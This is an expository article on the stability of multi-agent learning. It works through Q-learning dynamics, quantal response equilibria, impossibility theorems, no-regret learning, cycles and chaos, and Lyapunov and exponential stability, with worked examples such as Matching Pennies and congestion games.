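# Stability guarantees for learning agents: how far disturbances can push learned multi-agent behaviour

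## What does it mean for learning agents to reach an equilibrium?

In multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs, or agents, improve their behaviour by trial and error, and the outcome of each agent's choices depends on what the others do. Examples include pricing algorithms in the same market and robots on the same warehouse floor. In the usual account, which comes from game theory, this process might end at an equilibrium, a joint behaviour from which no agent gains by changing alone. Stability theory studies what happens near an equilibrium, particularly whether the agents return to it after a disturbance.

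### Games and equilibria

A game consists of a set of agents, a finite list of actions for each agent, and a payoff function that assigns every agent a number for every combination of actions. An agent's strategy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions, and the joint strategy lists the strategies of all agents. Since agents may randomise, the analysis uses expected payoffs. An agent's expected payoff is its average payoff over all combinations of actions, each weighted by its probability.

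Write uᵢ for the expected payoff of agent i and p₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else. A joint strategy p is a Nash equilibrium, in the standard form that Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, use, if

uᵢ(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, p₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative strategy xᵢ. The equilibrium is strict, as Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, define it, if the inequality is strict for every xᵢ other than pᵢ, so that a lone deviator always loses something. Strictness rules out randomising. An agent that mixes two actions at equilibrium must earn the same from both, or it would drop the worse one, and it can then shift weight between them at no cost. In a strict equilibrium every agent therefore plays a single action with certainty.

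Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a strict equilibrium. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) analyses a version in which two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while its partner earns 0. If both agents are defecting and one switches to cooperation alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 0. Both would earn more if they both cooperated, but the definition of equilibrium allows such outcomes because it only considers one agent switching at a time.

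### Q-learning with exploration

These definitions contain no time and no learning. To connect them with agents that adapt, one needs a learning rule, and much of the theory uses Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). In the simple form that suits repeated games, each agent keeps a running score Qᵢ for each of its actions i. After every round it updates the score with the reward rᵢ for that action:

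Qᵢ(next) = (1 − a) Qᵢ + a rᵢ

The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast new rewards displace old ones. With a = 0.1, if an action's score starts at 0 and the action pays 1 every round, the score rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. The influence of past rewards fades exponentially, as *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) shows for the continuous-time version. The reward depends on the other agents' current strategies, so the value each score tracks can change whenever those strategies do.

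The agent then turns scores into probabilities by the Boltzmann rule:

xᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/T)

Here T is the exploration rate. Suppose an agent has two actions whose scores differ by 1. At T = 10 it picks the higher-scoring one about 52 per cent of the time, at T = 1 about 73 per cent, and at T = 0.1 nearly always.

For proofs, theorists replace this round-by-round procedure with a differential equation. Kianercy and Galstyan cut time into short intervals, let the agent average its rewards within each one, and shrink the intervals to zero. The scores then obey dQᵢ/dt = a(rᵢ − Qᵢ). Under the Boltzmann rule the log-ratio of two probabilities, ln(xᵢ/xⱼ), equals (Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/T. Differentiating that ratio, and measuring time in units of T/a, gives

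d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) − T ln(xᵢ/xⱼ)

The first term moves probability towards whichever action currently pays more. The second pulls the agent back towards an even mix, and the pull grows as the strategy becomes more lopsided. Rewritten for a single probability, with r̄ for the agent's average reward under its current strategy, the same law reads

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (rᵢ − r̄) − T (ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ) ]

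This equation, one copy for every action of every agent, is the Q-learning dynamics.

An agent stops moving when the two terms cancel, that is, when

xᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/T)

for all its actions. A joint strategy at which this holds for every agent is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). It is the Boltzmann rule again, with the true expected payoffs in place of the learned scores. The economists McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 in a wider form, which *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) restates: any continuous response rule qualifies if it gives every action some probability and better actions more. The exponential version is the one that belongs to Q-learning, and Leonardos and colleagues show that at least one such resting point exists whenever all exploration rates are positive.

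A QRE is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, agents at the QRE cooperate about 0.03 per cent of the time at T = 0.25, 13 per cent at T = 1 and 42 per cent at T = 5. The QRE is also an exact Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each agent's payoff includes a bonus of T times the entropy (the randomness) of its own strategy. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence. As T falls to zero, the bonus vanishes and the QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium of the original game. As T grows without limit, the agents' strategies approach choosing uniformly at random.

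*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the differential equation as an approximation of the algorithm's expected behaviour. The equation replaces the one random outcome a real agent would see with the expected reward given the other agents' strategies, and it treats discrete updates as a smooth flow. A constant learning rate shared by all agents only changes how fast they move along the path. In practice, an agent that plays one action per round also learns nothing about the actions it didn't play, so the scores of rarely chosen actions become stale. Kianercy and Galstyan note that dividing each update by how often the action is chosen fixes this and leads back to the same equation. A theorem about the equation is therefore good evidence about slow, well-averaged learners but weaker evidence about fast, noisy ones.

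Setting T = 0 in the Q-learning dynamics leaves the replicator dynamics, dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), which biologists use to describe how a type's share of a population grows when it does better than average. The replicator dynamics belong to a family of learning rules called follow the regularised leader (FTRL). An FTRL agent tracks the total payoff yᵢ that each action would have earned so far and plays the strategy x that maximises Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ − h(x), where the penalty h discourages extreme strategies. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the entropic penalty h(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ yields the replicator dynamics, while a squared-distance penalty yields another member of the family, the projection dynamics. An FTRL agent gives payoffs from the first and most recent rounds the same weight, whereas a Q-learner with positive T gradually forgets old payoffs, and this forgetting produces the pull towards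 an even mix.

### Matching Pennies

The game of Matching Pennies is small enough to show all of this at once. Two agents each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the first agent wins 1 and the second loses 1; if they differ, the payoffs are reversed. Let x be the probability that the first agent plays heads and y the probability that the second does. Heads earns the first agent 2y − 1 on average and tails earns it 1 − 2y, a difference of 2(2y − 1). For the second agent the difference is −2(2x − 1). With the same exploration rate T for both, the learning equations are

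dx/dt = x(1 − x) [ 2(2y − 1) − T ln(x/(1 − x)) ]

dy/dt = y(1 − y) [ −2(2x − 1) − T ln(y/(1 − y)) ]

(Kianercy and Galstyan use payoffs of 1 and 0, which halves the payoff terms, and divide through by T.) At x = y = ½, both brackets are zero whatever T is. Half-half is the game's only Nash equilibrium and its only QRE. In most games, changing T moves the resting point, but here it affects only how the agents behave around it. The equilibrium is not strict, because an agent facing a half-half opponent earns zero whatever it does.

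Suppose a disturbance pushes the first agent to x = 0.6 while the second stays at ½. The second agent now gains from playing tails, so y begins to fall at a rate of 0.1. The first agent has no payoff reason to return while its opponent is still playing half-half. Only the exploration term draws it back, at a rate of about 0.097T, which is zero at T = 0. The existence of an equilibrium at half-half therefore doesn't guarantee that the agents will return to it.

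### Strategies that settle and states that settle

Matching Pennies has no environment for the players to act on, but in most applications the agents' actions change the state of an environment, such as a robot's position or a power grid's frequency. The literature then uses "stability" for both the agents' strategies and the state of the environment.

The learning dynamics describe how the agents' strategies change during learning, while the closed-loop dynamics describe how the environment's state changes once learning has stopped and the agents act with fixed policies (a policy is a strategy that may depend on the state). *Topology-Driven Anti-Entanglement Control for Soft Robots* (2026) writes the closed-loop dynamics for N agents as ds/dt = f(s, u₁, …, u_N), where s is the state and uᵢ is the action of agent i. Substituting the learned policies uᵢ = πᵢ(s) leaves an equation in s alone,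 which can be used to examine whether s returns to its target. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) likewise defines stability for a system in closed loop with a given policy. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) certify this kind of stability for policies that reinforcement learning has already produced, in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*.

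Neither kind of stability implies the other. A team of robots may hold its formation under today's policies and lose it after another round of training changes them. Conversely, policies can stop changing while the state keeps moving. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats both levels in one model, and its examples include a two-state version of Matching Pennies. Under any fixed set of policies, the environment moves at random between its states, but the share of time it spends in each settles. Policies in the model change slowly enough for those shares to settle first. If agents keep learning after deployment about as fast as their environment changes, this separation fails and one has to study the two processes together.

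### Perturbations, undesired behaviour and trust

A perturbation is any disturbance to the agents' strategies, payoffs or observations, to the environment, or to the set of agents. Four cases cover most of the theory and experiments.

The push to x = 0.6 was a one-off displacement that moved the agents but left the equations unchanged. Lasting noise acts in every round. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a set of test environments, models it with modules that alter the state or reward an agent observes, or the action it takes, at each step. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes both random Gaussian noise and disturbances that an attacker computes to mislead the agents.

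Wrong or changed payoffs are more serious because they can move the equilibrium. Suppose a faulty sensor credits the first agent with 2 instead of 1 when both play heads. The Nash equilibrium shifts from (½, ½) to x = ½, y = 0.4, so only the second agent's equilibrium strategy changes, even though its payoffs are correct. For learners with T = 1, the resting point moves to about x = 0.56, y = 0.44.

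The last kind of disturbance is a faulty or changed co-player. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) tests teams in which some members malfunction, under fault policies that include the worst case. If the second agent in Matching Pennies gets stuck on heads, the first agent's equation settles where ln(x/(1 − x)) = 2/T. At T = 1, the first agent plays heads 88 per cent of the time.

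Someone outside the game, usually the designer or a regulator, has to judge whether 88 per cent is a problem. "Undesired behaviour" here means actions or joint strategies that this person has marked as unacceptable. If the rule is that no agent may favour one side more than 80 per cent of the time, the jammed co-player leads to a violation at T = 1, but the payoff error above does not. If mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is marked as unacceptable, the equilibrium itself is the undesired behaviour. In their 2023 paper, Hussain and colleagues write that a unique equilibrium ensures that desired behaviours persist when something perturbs the system. That is reasonable for a displacement, provided the agents converge and the equilibrium is one that people want. It does not hold for a payoff error, which can move the equilibrium while leaving it unique.

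"Trusted" means that others can rely on the behaviour under stated conditions. One can state such conditions for the 80 per cent mark. The payoffs of the two actions in Matching Pennies never differ by more than 2, so an agent that starts from an even mix and follows the learning equation always keeps ln(x/(1 − x)) between −2/T and 2/T, whatever its opponent does. If T is at least 1.45, x therefore stays below 80 per cent. This guarantee no longer holds if the payoffs grow, if someone lowers T, or if the learner's steps are too large for the equation to describe them.

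## Why does the existence of an equilibrium say so little about behaviour?

### What Nash's theorem proves

In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that the agents may randomise. His proof uses a rule for adjusting any joint strategy. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes a version in which each agent moves some probability towards the actions whose payoff is currently above its average. The rule leaves a joint strategy unchanged only if no action has an above-average payoff, which makes that joint strategy a Nash equilibrium. Because the rule is continuous and always produces a joint strategy, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one joint strategy unchanged.

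A fixed point does not necessarily attract other points. Rotating a disc by 90 degrees leaves its centre in place, but repeating the rotation never brings any other point closer to the centre. Biggar and colleagues note that Nash's own adjustment rule can cycle.

The theorem therefore leaves open whether learning agents reach an equilibrium, which one they reach if there are several, whether they stay there after a disturbance, and whether the equilibrium survives a small change in the payoffs. For example, two agents might choose between A and B, each earning 1 if both play A and 0 otherwise. Both playing A is an equilibrium, and so is both playing B, because an agent who switches to A alone still earns 0. Under the replicator dynamics, however, both agents converge to A whenever each starts with any positive probability of playing it.

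If an agent that plays A alone earns 0.01 instead of 0, mutual B is no longer an equilibrium. If it earns −0.01, mutual B becomes a strict equilibrium, but two agents with the same starting strategy reach it only if they start out playing A less than about 1 per cent of the time. The original game is degenerate, because A and B are equally good replies to an agent that plays only B. Almost all games have no such ties, but several results below depend on them.

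### Two impossibility theorems

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that a broad class of learning rules is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. This undermines a common defence of the concept, that "the players will eventually get there", as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) put it in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*. Hart and Mas-Colell call a rule uncoupled if each agent's adjustment may depend on everybody's current strategy and on its own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. The replicator dynamics and Q-learning are both uncoupled.

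The theorem covers learning rules that are smooth, deterministic differential equations in the current strategies. To count as convergent, a rule must reach the equilibrium from every starting point, and small displacements near the equilibrium must die out exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell describe games, each with a single equilibrium, for which no uncoupled rule meets this standard for every game in even a small neighbourhood of the original.

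One of their proofs uses three agents in a circle, each of whom wants to choose differently from the next. At the only equilibrium, every agent plays each option with probability one half. If agent 3's payoffs change slightly, agent 1's equilibrium probability has to move, say to 0.51, to keep agent 3 indifferent, while the other two stay at one half. A convergent rule must then let agent 1 rest at 0.51. But agent 1 cannot detect the change, because its own payoffs are the same. It must therefore also rest at 0.51 in the original game, where that is not the equilibrium.

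The argument works for every value near one half and for every agent, so no agent corrects its own displacement. The Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each agent's motion responds to each agent's displacement, therefore has zeros on its diagonal. Displacements die out exponentially only if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, which is impossible here because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, zero. Q-learners with a positive exploration rate do correct their own displacements, but toward a quantal response equilibrium, which is usually a different point.

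Hart and Mas-Colell also list special families of games in which uncoupled rules do converge, such as two-agent zero-sum games, where an agent's own payoffs reveal the other's. Their sequel, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, whenever one exists. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that, for games with many agents, a simple rule finds such an equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. The impossibility result therefore concerns a guarantee for every game, and random search may do well in most large ones.

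Milionis and colleagues drop the requirement that the rule be uncoupled, so their theorem covers any continuous, deterministic rule without memory, even one designed with full knowledge of the game. Their example is a game with two agents and three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop in a four-dimensional space of joint strategies. If all motion settled on this loop and arbitrarily small disturbances could not carry the agents away from it, the rule would draw the whole strategy space continuously into a thin band around the loop. That is impossible because the band has a hole and the strategy space does not. Under any such rule, some agents must therefore cycle, settle on something other than an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium after an arbitrarily small disturbance.

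Milionis and colleagues state the result more strongly in their abstract, implying that every rule has starting points from which the agents never end up at an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier paper, give a simple counterexample, the rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight to it. In the loop game, this rule's only failure is that it doesn't make the whole loop stable. The published version of the earlier paper, *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), accordingly includes a stability requirement in its definition of convergence.

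The loop game is also degenerate, and suitable rules exist for nondegenerate games. But aiming for approximate equilibria does not remove the obstacle. Milionis and colleagues find games with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which, for ε up to about 0.09, no rule settles on exactly the set of joint strategies where no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. For a fixed ε such as 0.03, this remains true when all the payoffs change slightly, so these games are not isolated cases.

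### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Agents can go directly to an equilibrium only if they know where it is, and finding one is hard in general, even with two agents. The problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Hartline (2026) argues in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that if algorithms cannot find equilibria, individuals cannot either, since they too turn inputs into outputs by some process. This argument concerns the worst cases among large games and does not apply to Matching Pennies, which one can solve by hand.

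The hardness of computing an equilibrium does not immediately rule out learning, because a rule might take exponentially many steps that are each easy to compute. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether a single step can be computed in polynomial time. For the walk-straight rule it can't, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. This is because one step reveals a line on which the equilibrium lies, and they prove that searching a given line for an equilibrium takes only polynomial time. They conjecture that steps are similarly hard to compute for every rule that converges in all games, and show why the usual methods of proof are unlikely to settle the conjecture.

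A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls along every path of a system, which certifies that the system settles. It has been proven that if some convergent rule and its Lyapunov function could both be evaluated efficiently in every game, the complexity class PPAD would equal its subclass CLS, which complexity theorists think unlikely. Lyapunov functions that can be evaluated efficiently may still exist for particular families of games.

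### What no-regret learning guarantees

Much of computer science has settled for a weaker aim. An agent's regret is the amount by which the best single action, chosen with hindsight, would have beaten what the agent earned. Per round, after n rounds, it is

Regret = (1/n) [ maxₐ Σₜ uₐ(t) − Σₜ u(t) ]

where uₐ(t) is the payoff of action a in round t and u(t) is the payoff the agent received. Hartline gives a bound for exponential weights, an algorithm that multiplies an action's weight according to its past payoffs. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and h, and a suitable learning rate, expected regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, that is 0.017 per round, whatever the other agents do.

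If every agent's regret vanishes, the overall record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues describe this result as folklore in the field. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions from which no agent would gain, on average, by committing to one fixed action. The agents' choices may be correlated, as if they followed a shared signal. In a correlated equilibrium, an agent also cannot gain by replacing one of its actions with another each time that action comes up. Algorithms reach the set of correlated equilibria if they eliminate swap regret, which compares an agent's rewards with those it would have received by making such replacements.

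Both definitions concern only how often each combination occurs. The agents in Matching Pennies could play heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-tails and tails-heads, and then repeat the sequence. Each breaks even, and would also have broken even by always playing heads or always playing tails, so neither has any regret. Every combination occurs a quarter of the time, as at the half-half equilibrium, but anyone who has watched a few rounds can predict the rest.

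Agents without regret can even keep choosing strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other agents do. Suppose two drivers choose between two roads every day. Each road has a free lane and a lane with a toll of 0.1, and both drivers lose 1 if they take the same road. The toll lane is strictly dominated because the free lane on the same road is always cheaper by 0.1. Now suppose the drivers always take different roads, swap roads every day, and use only the toll lanes. Each pays 0.1 a day. A driver who had stuck to one free lane would have met the other every second day and lost an average of 0.5 a day. Neither driver therefore has regret, although both keep paying a toll they could avoid.

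Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that something similar can happen in linear congestion games, where agents share resources that get worse as more agents use them. Regret vanishes at the rate 1/t while all agents play strictly dominated actions in every round. They chose the learning algorithms to produce this outcome, so the theorem is not evidence that common algorithms behave this way, but it does mean that a regret bound alone cannot rule out such behaviour. Vanishing swap regret can rule it out, because a driver who replaced each toll lane with the free lane beside it would save 0.1 a day.

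### Cycles and chaos

In Matching Pennies, the replicator dynamics (the learning equations with T = 0) keep the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) constant. The earlier push to x = 0.6 therefore sends the pair round a closed loop: y falls to 0.4, x falls to 0.4, y rises to 0.6 and x returns to 0.6. The disturbance neither fades nor grows, and over a full loop x and y each average one half. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved a more general result for FTRL learners in two-agent zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which every action is used. They showed that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often.

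Real learners take steps of finite size, which can upset this balance. Suppose both agents update at once, moving for a short time a in the direction the equations give at the start of the step. Each step then multiplies a small distance from half-half by √(1 + a²). At a = 0.1 the distance grows by about 0.5 per cent per step, and the agents spiral outwards. The form of the step also matters. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three round-by-round models that all become the replicator dynamics as steps shrink, and find that they can behave in drastically different ways even in symmetric games with two agents and two actions.

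When two agents with two actions each learn in continuous time, their joint strategy is a point moving in a square. Paths in a plane cannot cross, so by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem the strategy approaches a resting point, a cycle or a combination of the two. Each further agent adds at least one dimension. With three or more dimensions, the motion can be chaotic, meaning that it stays bounded but never repeats, and tiny differences at the start grow until long-range prediction is useless. Milionis and colleagues cite 2018 numerical work by Sanders and others suggesting that chaos is typical outside special classes such as zero-sum games. They also cite examples of chaos in systems with few dimensions, so having few agents does not rule it out.

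Learning can be chaotic even when it meets the strictest regret guarantees. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game for six agents with two actions each in which the replicator dynamics are chaotic, even though swap regret vanishes at the rate 1/t and the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. The chaos requires a perfectly symmetric start, and a randomly chosen start has probability zero of being perfectly symmetric. In simulations, a tiny asymmetric disturbance ended the chaos, but the agents then moved to one of several cycles, depending on the disturbance, instead of coming to rest.

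### Worst-case equilibria that repel learners

One way to try to avoid these difficulties is to prove that every equilibrium is acceptable. The usual tool is the price of anarchy, the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In congestion games where a resource with x users costs ax + b, with a and b non-negative, the price of anarchy is at most 5/2. Piliouras and colleagues examined the equilibria that attain this limit and found that learners avoid them.

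In one textbook case, three agents each choose between a good bundle of two resources and a bad bundle of three, and the cost of using a resource equals its number of users. If all choose the good bundle, they share no resources and each has a cost of 2. If all choose the bad bundle, each has a cost of 5. An agent that switches alone still has a cost of 5, so this is an equilibrium, with a total cost 15/6 = 5/2 times the optimum. But if the other two agents choose the good bundle with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the third agent's expected cost is 2q₁ + 2q₂ lower with the good bundle than with the bad one. Any chance that another agent switches therefore gives an agent a reason to switch, as in the game with A and B.

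Congestion games have a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as an agent's cost when that agent alone switches. Learners that reduce their costs also lower the potential. In the three-agent case, the bad equilibrium is at the potential's maximum. In another textbook case, with four agents, it is a strict saddle, a point where the potential is level, as at the top of a mountain pass, but falls in some direction. Piliouras and colleagues prove for both cases that the bad equilibrium is unstable under any continuous learning rule that always lowers the potential away from equilibria. For a narrower class of smooth rules, they show that its region of attraction has zero volume. They expect the same of other games built to attain such limits but have not proved it. Learning can also become very slow near the saddle, so a short simulation could easily appear to have converged.

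Equilibria in which agents randomise have a related weakness in potential games. An agent's gain from switching actions does not depend on its own probabilities, so the matrix of second derivatives of the potential has zeros on its diagonal. Unless all its other entries are also zero, the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, and the potential decreases in some direction away from the equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell's proof used the same kind of zero diagonal.

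None of this refutes the bound of 5/2, since learners that avoid the worst equilibrium do better than it requires, but the bound predicts their behaviour poorly. The ratio also depends on how costs are counted. Adding a fixed charge of 10 to each agent's cost in the three-agent case lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 45/36 = 1.25 without changing anyone's incentives. Piliouras and colleagues show that the ratio has no upper limit if cost functions can include a negative constant, such as 2x − 1, even though these costs are still positive for one or more users.

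### A unique equilibrium that learners overshoot

Congestion games with very large populations look safer. Their equilibrium traffic flow is essentially unique and minimises the potential, and for costs that are polynomials of degree p the price of anarchy is only of order p/ln p. Piliouras and colleagues show that learners who respond too strongly can still miss the equilibrium. Take two identical roads, let x be the share of drivers on one of them, and let the cost of a road be its share raised to the power p. The even split is both the only equilibrium and the cheapest outcome. If the drivers use exponential weights with an effective step size a, the next day's share x′ satisfies

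ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − a [xᵖ − (1 − x)ᵖ]

Near the even split, each day multiplies a small deviation by 1 − ap/2ᵖ. Deviations shrink if a is below 2ᵖ⁺¹/p, which keeps this factor between −1 and 1. For p = 1 the limit is 4. At a = 3 a small deviation changes sign and halves each day. At a = 6 the share of drivers on each road ends up alternating daily between 93 and 7 per cent, at 1.74 times the cost of an even split.

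As a grows further, nearly everyone crowds onto the same road each day. With the population scaled to 1, the total cost then approaches 1, whereas an even split costs 2 × (1/2)ᵖ⁺¹ = 1/2ᵖ, so the inefficiency approaches 2ᵖ, or 16 for p = 4. In their conclusion, Piliouras and colleagues attribute this figure to a chaotic attractor, but the theorem derives it from a regular two-day alternation in the limit of very large steps. They demonstrate chaos separately, for a different learning rule on two unequal roads.

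Smaller steps restore convergence. The effective step size a is roughly εNᵖ, where ε is the drivers' learning rate and N is the number of drivers, so stability requires ε to stay below about 2ᵖ⁺¹/(pNᵖ). For 100 drivers and p = 2, that limit is 0.0004. However, smaller steps also make drivers respond slowly to real changes in traffic. With m roads and the usual step sizes, which shrink as 1/√t, the time needed to come within a fixed percentage of the equilibrium cost grows at least as fast as m²ᵖ.

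Piliouras and colleagues grant that a designer who knows N and p could choose a good learning rate, but they doubt that independent agents would coordinate on one. This is less of a problem for a fleet whose single operator can set every vehicle's learning rate, but the right setting still depends on demand. Small deviations vanish fastest at a = 2ᵖ/p, which is half the stability limit. With ε fixed, a grows in proportion to Nᵖ. When p = 4, a 19 per cent rise in the number of drivers therefore doubles a, which takes it from the fastest-converging value to the stability limit while the equilibrium remains an even split.

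## What kinds of stability are there, and what does each guarantee?

The even split on the two roads is an equilibrium at any step size, but small deviations from it die out only if the drivers' step size is below a certain limit. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems near a target, has several precise definitions of "die out". They cover different disturbances, and some give much stronger guarantees than others.

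### Staying close and coming back

Write p(t) for the joint strategy at time t, p\* for an equilibrium and ‖p(t) − p\*‖ for the distance between them. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

‖p(0) − p\*‖ < δ implies ‖p(t) − p\*‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0.

Lyapunov stability means that the agents stay as close to the equilibrium as anyone likes, provided that the initial displacement is small enough, but they need not return to it. In Matching Pennies without exploration (T = 0), the push to x = 0.6 sends the agents round a loop that stays about 0.1 away from half-half, so half-half is Lyapunov stable but the displacement never fades. Small displacements can therefore add up, and a second push of 0.1 as the first agent passes through 0.6 again makes the loop about twice as wide.

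Asymptotic stability also guarantees a return to equilibrium after a small enough disturbance. The equilibrium p\* must be Lyapunov stable, and p(t) must converge to p\* from every start within some distance of it. Both conditions are needed because p(t) can move far from p\* before converging to it. For example, imagine a clock hand that always moves clockwise but slows to a halt as it approaches 12. It ends at 12 from every start, but a nudge slightly past 12 sends it all the way round the dial first.

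Exponential stability also sets a speed. There must be constants C and λ > 0 such that, from all nearby starts,

‖p(t) − p\*‖ ≤ C e^(−λt) ‖p(0) − p\*‖.

Without such a rate, the return can be very slow. If a deviation e shrinks at speed e³, it takes 150 units of time to fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and another 600 to fall to 0.025.

### Matching Pennies in continuous time and in rounds

Let u = x − ½ and v = y − ½ be the two agents' deviations from half-half. For small deviations, the learning equations of Matching Pennies reduce to

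du/dt = −Tu + v

dv/dt = −u − Tv

The eigenvalues of this system are −T ± i. The real part, −T, is the rate at which deviations grow or shrink, and the imaginary part means that the agents circle the equilibrium once every 2π ≈ 6.3 units of time. For any positive T, half-half is exponentially stable with rate T. At T = 0.1, each loop cuts the distance to the equilibrium by almost half. At T = 0, the real part is zero and the eigenvalues alone don't determine whether deviations grow or shrink, but the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is conserved, so the loops close.

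Real agents, however, update their scores in rounds. Suppose that in each round both agents update the scores of both actions with the expected rewards. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between each agent's scores for heads and tails. Near half-half, the Boltzmann rule turns a score difference D into a deviation of about D/(4T), and the Q-update becomes

D₁(next) = (1 − a) D₁ + (a/T) D₂

D₂(next) = (1 − a) D₂ − (a/T) D₁

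Each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √[(1 − a)² + (a/T)²]. This factor is below 1 exactly when

a < 2T²/(1 + T²).

At T = 0.1, the limit on the learning rate is about 0.0198. With a learning rate of 0.01, deviations shrink by 0.5 per cent a round and halve in about 139 rounds, whereas the differential equation predicts 69. With a learning rate of 0.05, they grow by about 7 per cent a round and double in about ten. The deviations can't grow forever because the scores stay between −1 and 1, but the agents do not settle.

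For small exploration rates T, the limit on the learning rate is roughly 2T², so halving T cuts the limit to about a quarter. The exploration rate also limits how fast deviations shrink. At T = 0.1, no learning rate shrinks them by more than about 0.5 per cent a round.

### Stability belongs to the game and the learning rule together

Half-half is the equilibrium in all these cases, so the equilibrium alone does not determine stability. The stakes of the game matter as well as the learning rule. If the stakes in Matching Pennies double from 1 to 2, half-half remains the equilibrium, but the learning-rate limit at T = 0.1 drops to about 0.005. Learners with a rate of 0.01, which returned to half-half at the lower stakes, now drift away from it by 1 per cent a round.

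A different rule can also stabilise the game without any exploration. Suppose agents with T = 0 respond to a crude forecast of payoffs, equal to the current payoffs plus k times their rate of change. The eigenvalues become (−k ± i)/(1 + k²), so deviations fade for every positive k. Real agents would have to estimate the rate of change from past payoffs, so they would need to store something besides their current strategy.

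Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study rules with such extra internal variables. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem does not apply to these rules because it covers only rules that depend on current strategies. Toonsi and Shamma show that for almost any game with an equilibrium in which every agent randomises over all its actions, some uncoupled rule with extra variables makes that equilibrium locally stable. No single rule works for all games, because there are pairs of games for which any rule that stabilises the mixed equilibrium of one fails to stabilise that of the other. In simulations of a three-agent game in an earlier paper, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), one agent with an extended rule stabilises the equilibrium while the others use a standard rule, but this stops working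 if the payoffs change too much.

*Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) shows that two agents can settle stably at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium when each adjusts a continuous action in the direction that improves its own payoff. One agent may stay at what is locally its worst action because the other agent's reactions keep it there. Seeing learners settle and return after a push is therefore not enough to show that they have reached a Nash equilibrium.

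### How a Lyapunov function proves stability

Eigenvalues describe stability only close to an equilibrium. A Lyapunov function can cover a larger area and does not require solving the learning equations. It is a function V of the joint strategy that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and that decreases along every path.

The proof has two steps. First, let c be the lowest value of V at distance ε from the equilibrium. Agents that start close enough for V to be below c stay within ε, because V would have to rise for them to get that far. Second, V keeps falling but can't go below zero, so it must approach a limit. That limit can't be positive, because the agents would then stay away from the equilibrium and V would keep falling at some minimum speed. V therefore tends to zero, and the agents return to the equilibrium. If we know only that V never rises, only the first step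 holds, which proves Lyapunov stability but not that the agents return.

For Matching Pennies, a suitable function is

V = −½ ln[16 x(1 − x) y(1 − y)].

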